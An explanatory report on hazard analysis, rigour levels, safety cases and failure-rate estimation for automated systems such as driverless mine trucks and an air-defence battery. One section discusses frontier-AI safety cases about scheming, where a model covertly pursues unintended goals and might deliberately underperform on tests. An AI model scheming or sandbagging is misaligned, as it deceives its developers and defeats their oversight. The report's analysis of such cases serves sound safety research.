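| Software on the truck | Accelerate, brake, steer | Scanners, radar, cameras, commands from the traffic software |
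| Driver of a pickup | Drive on, give way | View of the road, signs, radio |

Every source of commands relies on a picture of the situation, which the handbook calls a *process model*. The traffic software's picture consists of a map and reported positions. If either is wrong, the software can send a truck into an occupied junction even when its code has no faults.

The third step is to list the *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe when it is given, when it is not given, when it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or when it lasts too long or ends too soon. Each entry records the source, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most because engineers would never build in a command that was always dangerous.

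In this example, "proceed" is a permission that stays in force until the traffic software ends it.

| Error | Unsafe control action | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The software lets a truck proceed while a pickup is approaching (H-1). | The software must give permission only if no other vehicle is in the junction or moving towards it within 210 metres. |
| Not given | The software never lets a waiting truck proceed, and the queue blocks an ambulance (H-2). | The software must alert the controller once a truck has waited two minutes. |
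| Given too early | The software lets a truck proceed while the vehicle ahead still has its trailer in the junction (H-1). | The software must wait until the full length of the vehicle ahead is clear. |
| Given too late | A radio delay holds up the command, and the junction is no longer clear when it arrives (H-1). | The truck must ignore any command more than two seconds old. |
| Stopped too soon | The software ends the permission while the truck is halfway across, and the truck stops there (H-1, H-2). | A truck already in the junction must finish crossing unless something is in its way. |
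| Kept up too long | The permission is still in force when the truck returns, so it crosses without waiting (H-1). | The permission must end when the truck leaves the junction. |

A simple calculation comes close to the 210 metres. Suppose a loaded truck accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and has to travel 40 metres to clear the junction. That takes √(2 × 40 / 0.5), or about 12.6 seconds, in which a pickup at 50 km/h covers 176 metres. If the truck's command is two seconds old, the pickup covers another 28 metres, for a total of 204.

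Writing the requirements side by side also exposes conflicts between them. A busy junction may seldom have 210 clear metres, so the requirement that prevents collisions makes long queues more likely. The mine might then need a traffic signal for pickups or a different road layout. The table does not show how much testing each requirement needs. Armed forces decide this partly by sorting software into control categories.

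The last step is to find the scenarios behind each unsafe action. For example, the software might let a truck proceed while a pickup is approaching because the pickup's transmitter is off and the software treats the missing signal as an empty road. A road crew may have moved the junction last week without updating the map, so the software checks the wrong patch of ground. Or the pickup may be in a radio dead spot, and its last reported position is 20 seconds old. Each scenario adds a requirement. Because a transmitter may be off, the software must treat any vehicle it cannot locate as possibly in the junction.

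The analyst also looks for cases where the command is right but the result is still dangerous. The software may command the truck to hold, but the truck may slide on a wet ramp. Or the pickup driver may see a truck slow down, assume it is giving way, and pull out.

Building scenarios depends heavily on the analyst's imagination, and beginners get stuck on it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, therefore proposes a fixed format for scenarios, which also makes it easier for a reviewer to spot gaps. STPA-Sec, a variant of STPA, covers deliberate attacks. *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems*, an MIT thesis, uses it to work out how an attacker could make unsafe the "autonomous-stop" command that a shovel operator sends to a driverless truck.

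### Does STPA find more hazards?

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, in every comparison, and it cost much less. Leveson created the method, though, and others are less enthusiastic. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues screened more than 600 papers, kept 20, and judged the comparisons between old and new methods "quite equivocal".

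They also ran three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. One was about driverless haul trucks, and the others covered automated underground mining and a remotely operated coal plant. The participants tried four methods, for a little over an hour each: a facilitated brainstorm called HAZID, a version of FMEA, STPA, and SAfER, which concentrates on how people choose between strategies. All four produced similar information. Participants found FMEA awkward for analysing interactions between humans and machines. They liked STPA's diagram, but some complained that the method ignored existing layers of protection.

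Average effectiveness ratings ranged from 3.70 out of 5 for FMEA to 3.96 for SAfER, with STPA at 3.83. These ratings came from only eight or nine people at the two workshops that did not cover haul trucks, too few to rank the methods. An hour is also too short to test how thorough a method is when most participants had never used it. Hassall and colleagues recommend combining methods, which seems right for the mine. A brainstorm can cover the whole site with little effort, and STPA can then examine the few commands that could kill someone.

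No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the UK's defence laboratory Dstl, treat completeness as a claim that needs its own argument and evidence. They record specific doubts about that claim, such as hazards that nobody has dealt with, and then try to answer each doubt.

### A checklist for military systems

Armed forces also have to find legal and ethical hazards, such as a weapon that cannot recognise a surrender. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) provides a checklist of these hazards, compiled at CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy. The checklist covers autonomous systems of every kind, whereas the risk framework by Blanchard and colleagues covers only weapons.

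The CNA team collected 4,641 concerns that other people had already raised in almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, national AI strategies, papers by campaigners against autonomous weapons, and studies of facial recognition and automated loan decisions. The team removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy did not create, concerns that were neither legal nor ethical, and any that nobody could test or act on. They wrote the remaining 565 as questions and grouped similar ones into 13 categories, or "dimensions". These include command and control, continuous legal accountability, adequate testing, and the length and geographic extent of a mission. Specialists in the Defense Department then commented on the list.

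The team chose not to rank the questions, because their importance depends on the mission. The number of mentions would not have been a good measure of importance either, since the ability to recognise a surrender came up in only two of the documents.

If the programme office for the air-defence battery used the list, its manager would discard the questions that do not apply and divide the rest into *threshold* requirements, which the battery must meet, and *objective* requirements, which it should meet if there is money. Each remaining question would then become a contract clause. In CNA's example, the question whether a system can recognise symbols such as the Red Cross becomes a statement that it *shall* recognise them.

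Any risk the programme leaves untreated passes to the commander who receives the battery. Before an operation, the commander goes through the relevant questions with a military lawyer, including whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. If enemy jamming could cut the link, the system may be unable to do so, and the commander must find a remedy or accept the risk.

The list is useful because it combines the concerns of supporters and opponents of these weapons, who seldom work from the same document. But it includes only concerns written down by 2021 and omits purely technical and operational risks, so it cannot replace a method like STPA. Stumborg and colleagues describe the items as measurable and testable, which is optimistic because they are yes-or-no questions. A system that recognises a Red Cross only nine times out of ten could get a "yes". To be enforceable, the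 contract clause needs a success rate and a description of the test conditions.

### Systems whose functions nobody can list

These methods all need a description of what the system does. A haul truck is easy to describe because it loads, drives, dumps and parks. A household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language is much harder to describe, because nobody can list everything an owner might ask for. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGOS* that conventional hazard analysis fails here because it starts from a finite list of functions.

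Open-ended instructions affect STPA less than most methods. A robot's motors and a software agent's permissions are fixed, so an analyst can still list commands such as "close the gripper" or "send the payment". But whether a command is dangerous depends on the context, and the possible contexts are as open-ended as the instructions.

ARGOS uses a language model to identify possible hazards for each instruction. In one example, a robot has to deliver hot soup while a child is playing. The program picks out key items such as "child" and "delivery" and looks up their physical attributes in a rule base written by experts, such as that children move suddenly and deliveries need to stay level. The language model then works out how these attributes could combine to cause harm. For instance, the child could run in front of the robot, causing an emergency stop that spills the soup and scalds the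 child. In a second stage, the model receives the relevant safety standard and the robot's hardware limits, and writes a requirement that a robot carrying something hot must limit how hard it brakes, even when a collision is possible.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10 for how well its scenarios captured rare hazards, compared with 6.4 for the same model with a plain prompt. A prompt that made the model reason step by step about the physics scored lowest, at 5.3, because the results were repetitive. In one case, they described a risk of slipping six times. An AI judge was a poor guide to rare hazards, since it gave scores about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers did and rated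 the step-by-step scenarios slightly above the plain ones.

These scores measure how good the scenarios look to a reviewer, not what share of the real hazards ARGOS finds. The program still depends on a finite list, since the experts' rule base has to contain the attribute that matters. A hundred risk factors form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and Chen and colleagues stopped at combinations of three factors to keep the work manageable. They present ARGOS as an aid to experts, and the tests support that description.

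### Using language models to look for hazards

Engineers also use language models for the older methods. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several tests. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. Charalampidou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write unsafe control actions for STPA, and experts had to correct about half. Qi and colleagues tried four models on HAZOP, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. These studies date from 2023 to 2025, and models have since improved so much that the error rates are probably out of date.

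Siddique's main argument is that even if the models made no errors, their list of hazards could be incomplete, and an analyst who reads it first may find it harder to notice what is missing. The draft shapes how the analyst thinks, and checking it takes time that could have gone into looking for other hazards. Analysts may also doubt a hazard that the AI did not mention, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

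Siddique puts illustrative numbers on these effects. An analyst working alone finds 85% of hazards, and the AI finds 65%. After reading the AI's draft, the analyst can think of only 80% of the possible hazards, spends 30% of the effort on new ones, keeps 70% of those the AI lacks, and has 60% of the usual time. Siddique multiplies these together, so the share of hazards found is

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68.

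| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One analyst, no AI | 85% |
| AI writes a draft, one analyst reviews it | 68% |
| Analyst does the reasoning, AI formats the documents | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Analyst writes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

None of these percentages was measured, and the ranking could easily change. With the same formula, three analysts would reach 88% without any AI. The 90% assumes that the first analyst gets the full time. If managers cut that time by 40% as well, the figure drops to 67%, no better than reviewing a draft. A stronger model would change the result too. Siddique writes that reviewing a draft matches the lone analyst once the AI finds 74% of hazards by itself, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%. Current models may well exceed that on some tasks, but nobody can check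 without a complete list of hazards to compare them with.

The best real evidence Siddique cites comes from outside safety engineering. In a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. An AI draft could therefore plausibly make an analyst perform worse, though how much worse in hazard analysis is unknown.

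Having analysts write their own list of hazards before they see the AI's is an easy precaution, provided they keep enough time to do it properly. They should also save that list with a date, because an outside assessor has no other way to tell whether a finished hazard table began as an analyst's own work or as an AI draft.

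## Deciding how much evidence each delegated decision needs

Once the hazards are listed, engineers have to decide how much work each one deserves. No mine can analyse every line of a truck's software as if lives depended on it, and most lines don't affect safety. Engineers therefore set a *level of rigour* for each function, which is the amount of analysis and testing they require before they trust the software to handle a hazard. They can't easily set it with the risk matrix they usually use for brakes and pumps, because the matrix combines severity with probability, and they seldom know the probability for software.

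### Why risk matrices work poorly for software

Software faults are design errors, so engineers cannot estimate their probability from a rate of wear, as they can for brakes. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data.

Matrices also have mathematical faults that affect every kind of hazard. According to *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks get the same rating. In MIL-STD-882E, the top severity category starts at one death or a loss of $10 million, so the death of one pickup driver and the deaths of 300 airline passengers fall into the same category.

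A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second, but an earlier edition of the military standard gives it the lower risk rating. The current edition would probably do the same, because it rates a frequent negligible event "medium" and a frequent marginal one "serious".

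Cox warns that risk matrices can be worse than random when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard at a site. A hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is low on both axes and has an expected harm of 0.14. One with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 gets a higher rating, though its expected harm is only 0.035. In this example, every hazard with the lowest rating has greater expected harm than every hazard with a higher one. Safety work often involves both mild, frequent hazards and severe, rare ones, and shared faults in a driverless fleet make the contrast sharper.

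Analysts can also disagree about the inputs. Krisper's example is the car safety standard ISO 26262, which distinguishes situations that arise "a few times a year" from those that arise "once a month or more often", without a clear boundary between them. A small change in a borderline score can lower the required integrity level by one step, which may halve the development effort. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to prefer the lower score.

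The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. This is a more modest use, but a matrix that ranks hazards wrongly may also screen out the wrong ones. Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and simulation. This is clearly better where data exist, but a new software function lacks the probability that both methods need.

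### Control categories in MIL-STD-882E

The US military bases the rigour required for each software function on the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has over it, leaving out probability. Analysts assign the function one of five *control categories*, then use that category and the severity to look up its *criticality index*, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
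|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, and nothing can reliably step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
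| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage and losses of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses of at least $1 million. The two lower categories cover lesser injuries and losses.

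Each index has a minimum set of tasks:

- Index 1: analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth.
- Index 2: do the same without the code analysis.
- Index 3: analyse only the requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth.
- Index 4: carry out safety-specific tests.
- Index 5: do no safety work, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function doesn't affect safety.

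If a programme does not complete the tasks for index 1, it must record a high risk. Its manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal request to accept the risk. The recorded risk is serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. This rule is sensible because it stops a programme from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety.

Completing the tasks does not produce a failure rate. A team could analyse all the code and still not know whether the software will fail once in a thousand launches or once in a million.

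### The air-defence battery, from advising to firing alone

Suppose the hazard is that the air-defence battery shoots down a friendly aircraft and kills its crew. The severity is catastrophic however the battery works, so only the control category can change the index.

| How the battery works | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Software sorts tracks by urgency, and an officer identifies each aircraft by other means. | 4 | 3 |
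| Software recommends a launch. An officer must approve it, and several independent safeguards check the aircraft's identity. | 3 | 2 |
| Software recommends a launch, and the officer has only the computer's picture to go by. | 2 | 1 |
| Software fires by itself, but an independent device has time to block a wrong launch. | 2 | 1 |
| Software fires by itself, and nothing can block a wrong launch in time. | 1 | 1 |

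Category 3 is for cases with redundant sources of information, and an officer with twenty seconds and one screen has none. The software therefore needs as much analysis as software that fires alone, because a person's approval lowers the required rigour only if that person has independent grounds for refusing. These classifications involve judgement, and another analyst might put this officer in category 3.

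If the battery fires by itself, a crew that can stop only the second wrong launch does not move it out of category 1.

The table also shows a weakness of the standard. For a catastrophic hazard, the index reaches its maximum before the battery is autonomous enough to fire by itself, so removing the last safeguard does not increase the work the standard requires. The index does not depend on how many missiles the battery carries or how many batteries run the same software, either. Four wrong launches count the same as 160, although 160 could do much more damage.

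### Has a newer edition replaced it?

Edition E of MIL-STD-882 still appears to be in force. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) amended it, mainly to add the Pentagon's policy on reducing civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a Pentagon working group then found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend a new edition F, a civilian standard or cancellation. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites edition E with Change 1. It also adapts the rules for one test complex, which treats "serious" software risks as "high".

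The definitions and general requirements in the 2012 text do not mention AI or machine learning. The control categories apply to any software, so an analyst can easily classify a neural network, but the tasks that follow are difficult.

### The Navy proposal for machine learning

Analysing code reveals little about a neural network, because the code is mostly generic arithmetic and the network's behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work on weapons safety for the US Navy, give an example in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). Index 1 normally requires a code test showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A network could pass this test and still misread an unfamiliar radar track. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that the full set of index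 1 tasks is probably impossible to complete for a machine-learning function.

The paper's main advice is to give the function less control, ideally by adding a person or conventional equipment that can check its output. If the hazard is catastrophic, this could move the function to category 3 and index 2. It would then no longer need code analysis, but it would still need design analysis. The paper lists as an open question what design analysis means when even the developer barely understands how a network works.

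They also propose additions to the standard's hazard tables. A function counts as AI if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, or trained it on only a sample of the cases that could arise. The battery's target classifier would qualify. Its developers would have to explain why ordinary code could not do the job and why nothing can check the output. If no check is possible, they must document the expected success rate, the origin of the training data, and whether outsiders will review the data and the success rate. They would also have to answer questions about corrupted inputs. For example, if a damaged radar message could mislead the classifier, do the training data contain enough realistic examples of such damage?

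Nagy and Sivapragasam developed these questions on a fictional system in which two robots carry dangerous packages to one recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The system was still unfinished at the time, and their recommendations are not Navy policy. The questions would probably improve conversations between developers and safety engineers, particularly the one about whether the function needs AI at all. But they don't set a standard for acceptable answers, so a developer could answer all of them with weak evidence. Three years later, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presented initiatives by the US Army's aviation and missile safety office on the same problem.

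### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, starts from a target failure rate. It covers *safety functions*, such as automatically closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Engineers work out how much the function must reduce the risk, which determines its *safety integrity level* (SIL).

| Level | Chance of failure when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
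|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel would reach bursting point once every ten years without the trip, and the tolerable rate is one burst in 5,000 years. The trip may fail at most once in 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

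Engineers use these bands to calculate how often hardware will fail at random, but the bands do not solve the problem of estimating how likely software is to fail. For software, the standard lists development and testing methods and recommends them more strongly at higher levels, much as MIL-STD-882E does. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and contains no method for checking a trained network.

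ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses this gap by classifying AI in two ways. Its *usage levels* describe how the AI relates to safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions | A network detects a person and applies a truck's emergency brake. |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks whether the brake's sensors are healthy. |
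| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety system, with or without automated decisions | An AI tool writes or reviews braking software. |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner sends trucks closer together, so the brake acts more often. |
| D | Cannot affect the safety system, because engineers have separated the two | A program forecasts how many tyres the mine will need. |

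The other classification concerns how far existing methods apply. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would be sufficient. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A network that detects people for an emergency brake would probably be A1 and Class II, while a general-purpose language model in the same role would probably be Class III today.

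It is therefore usually easier to leave accident prevention to a simple conventional device and keep the AI outside it, at level C or D. Level C still needs care. If an AI controller at the plant let the pressure rise to a dangerous level once a year instead of once a decade, the same trip would have to work all but once in every 5,000 times it was needed, which would require SIL 3.

A technical report can only give information. ISO and IEC intend the newer TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, to turn this approach into requirements, with guidance and worked examples.

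### What a safety case is

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Completed tasks and test results do not provide that argument by themselves. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries later adopted it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader version for the US military, an "assurance case", which must also show that the system achieves its purpose.

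A very small safety case for the junction at the mine, with invented evidence, might look like this:

- *Claim:* In dry weather, no driverless truck enters the junction while another vehicle is in it or approaching.
- *Argument:* A truck enters only with permission, and the traffic software gives permission only when the junction and its approaches are clear. If both statements are true, the claim follows.
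- *Evidence about the truck:* Engineers withheld permission in 500 trials on a test track, and the truck stopped every time.
- *Evidence about the traffic software:* In 20,000 simulated crossings, the software never gave permission while another vehicle was near.
- *Doubt:* The simulation assumed that every pickup had a working transmitter.

Unlike a folder of test results, the argument shows why the evidence is relevant. It also makes the weak point easier to find. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a *defeater*. The mine has to resolve it, perhaps by making trucks wait whenever a pickup's signal disappears, or a manager has to accept the remaining risk.

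### Criticism of safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also started to write safety cases. Google DeepMind published one for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities.

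Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) reports that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also had not published an analysis of how critical the decision was, so an outsider could not judge whether the evidence was sufficient. The reviewers' own analysis suggested that the decision was highly critical.

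The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth by citing two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything, because ordinary checks failed to stop a harmful change. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike case is a strong counterexample, with losses of perhaps $2 billion in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

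The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that the model lacked expert stealth on those particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not deliberately underperforming. The reviewers praised the case as unusually clear. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

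Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, make the more general criticism that AI developers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Developers tend to write the case after building the model, and to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing bad. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a birdstrike test is only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the case during design, keep a log of hazards, and record the controls they apply in training, at release and in use.

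Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are the right exercise, because writing one encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe when they should be collecting evidence about whether it is. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt gives companies less than a 20% chance of producing such cases if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts.

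Feakins and colleagues reply that the objection about bias describes "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision already taken. For a proper safety case, a team gathers evidence about risks throughout development, which is what Greenblatt wants. This reply is only partly convincing, because a team that starts early has more chances to discover problems but still wants to release the system. Outside reviewers who try to show that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did, address that bias more directly.

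Even a good safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. Writing one used to require understanding, but AI can now produce a coherent one quickly, and managers under time pressure may approve it without understanding the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the decision-maker also write a personal statement of understanding. They would have to explain the safety argument, predict how the system will behave, challenge the case, revise it when the facts change, and list what they do not understand. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

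## Estimating how often the system will fail, before and during use

The safety case for the mine's junction cites 500 trials in which the truck always stopped when it had no permission to proceed. This result shows that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 170, not that the truck will always stop. Engineers often cannot run enough trials to show a much lower rate before the system goes into use, so some of the evidence has to come from limited, closely watched use.

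### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p at which that record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

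p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Each failure during testing raises the number of trials needed.

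| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The table assumes that the software stays the same after a failure. If the developers fix the fault, they have a new version, and strictly speaking, the count starts again.

A good system can also fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

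### The battery and the road

Suppose a failure of the air-defence battery means labelling a friendly aircraft as hostile. A test range that flies 20 friendly aircraft past the battery every working day gets about 5,000 encounters a year, so it would take six years to get the 30,000 encounters without an error needed to show an error rate below one in 10,000. Even that rate might not be good enough, since it would mean about 300 errors in a campaign with three million encounters, like that of the Patriot batteries in Iraq. To show that the battery would make fewer than one error on average in three million encounters, the range would need nine million encounters without an error, which would take 1,800 years.

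Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

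By June 2026, Waymo had driven almost as far as the shorter of these distances, though its software changed along the way. Both distances had once seemed out of reach, but commercial use produced miles far faster than a test fleet could have.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aircraft controls have a much stricter target, often no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that no realistic test can demonstrate that software meets this target. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000.

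Butler and Finelli also considered a majority vote among separately written programs, the method that Knight and Leveson had tested. If the programs failed independently, each could be modestly reliable and the whole system would still be extremely reliable. But engineers would have to show that the programs almost never fail together, which takes as much testing as showing extreme reliability in a single program.

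Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a clean record. Suppose the observer starts with no view about the failure rate λ, so that all values seem equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t·e^(−λt), and the chance of another s hours without a failure is

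∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running a second year without failing. Reaching 99% confidence in the next year takes 99 failure-free years. A test of realistic length can convince an observer that the failure rate is one per billion hours only if the observer was nearly convinced beforehand, on grounds such as a simple design or a mathematical proof.

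Both papers concern ultra-low failure rates, but many delegated decisions can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours. Testers can show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 by running 3,000 trials without a failure, if those trials meet the assumptions behind the formula.

### What breaks the calculation

The trials may resemble one another too closely. Suppose the battery's testers run 30,000 simulated encounters by varying the speeds and angles in each of 300 scenarios a hundred times. If the software handles every variation of a scenario alike, they have effectively run 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100. In less extreme cases, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 encounters are equivalent to about 2,750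 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 1 in 900.

The system may also face situations unlike those in its training or tests, a problem researchers call *distribution shift*. Suppose the battery's true error rate is 1 in 10,000 in tested conditions. If 1% of real encounters involve something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of jamming, and the battery gets 5% of those wrong, its overall error rate is about 6 in 10,000. More trials in the tested conditions would not reveal this higher rate.

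An opponent who adapts makes the estimate even less reliable, because the opponent chooses which situations the system faces. If the battery fails to detect one missile in 10,000 because of an unusual flight path, an enemy who discovers that path can send every missile along it. A mine is less likely to face an opponent, but people there adapt too. Pickup drivers who learn that the trucks always give way may start cutting in front of them.

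Finally, past evidence may no longer apply if the system has changed. Boeing flew hundreds of test hours in prototypes of the T-7A, a piloted training jet, but the design then changed so much that the Pentagon cannot use those hours to judge the aircraft's operational performance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *test and evaluation* page. Software changes much more often than airframes. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that armed forces can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. If the battery got a new version every month, its testers would need 1,000 failure-free encounters a day to show a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 for each version.

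### Simulation, searching for failures and starting beliefs

Simulation allows many more trials than live testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes simulators that run faster than real time and can cover trillions of scenarios. A trillion runs without a failure would put the simulated system's failure rate below 3 in a trillion. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the share of cases in which the real system fails and the simulated one does not. Only live trials can measure that share. If 300 live encounters all match the simulation, the share could still be 1%, so the proven bound on the real failure rate is no lower than the live trials alone would give.

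Simulation is much more useful for deciding what to test. The guidebook recommends running large, cheap batches of simulations first, dropping the conditions in which the system obviously fails or easily succeeds, and using the expensive live tests on the rest. It also warns that methods covering many situations rely on simplifying assumptions, which reduce their accuracy. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), takes a similar view in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which calls live testing of every combat scenario infeasible and says testers should keep comparing simulations with physical tests.

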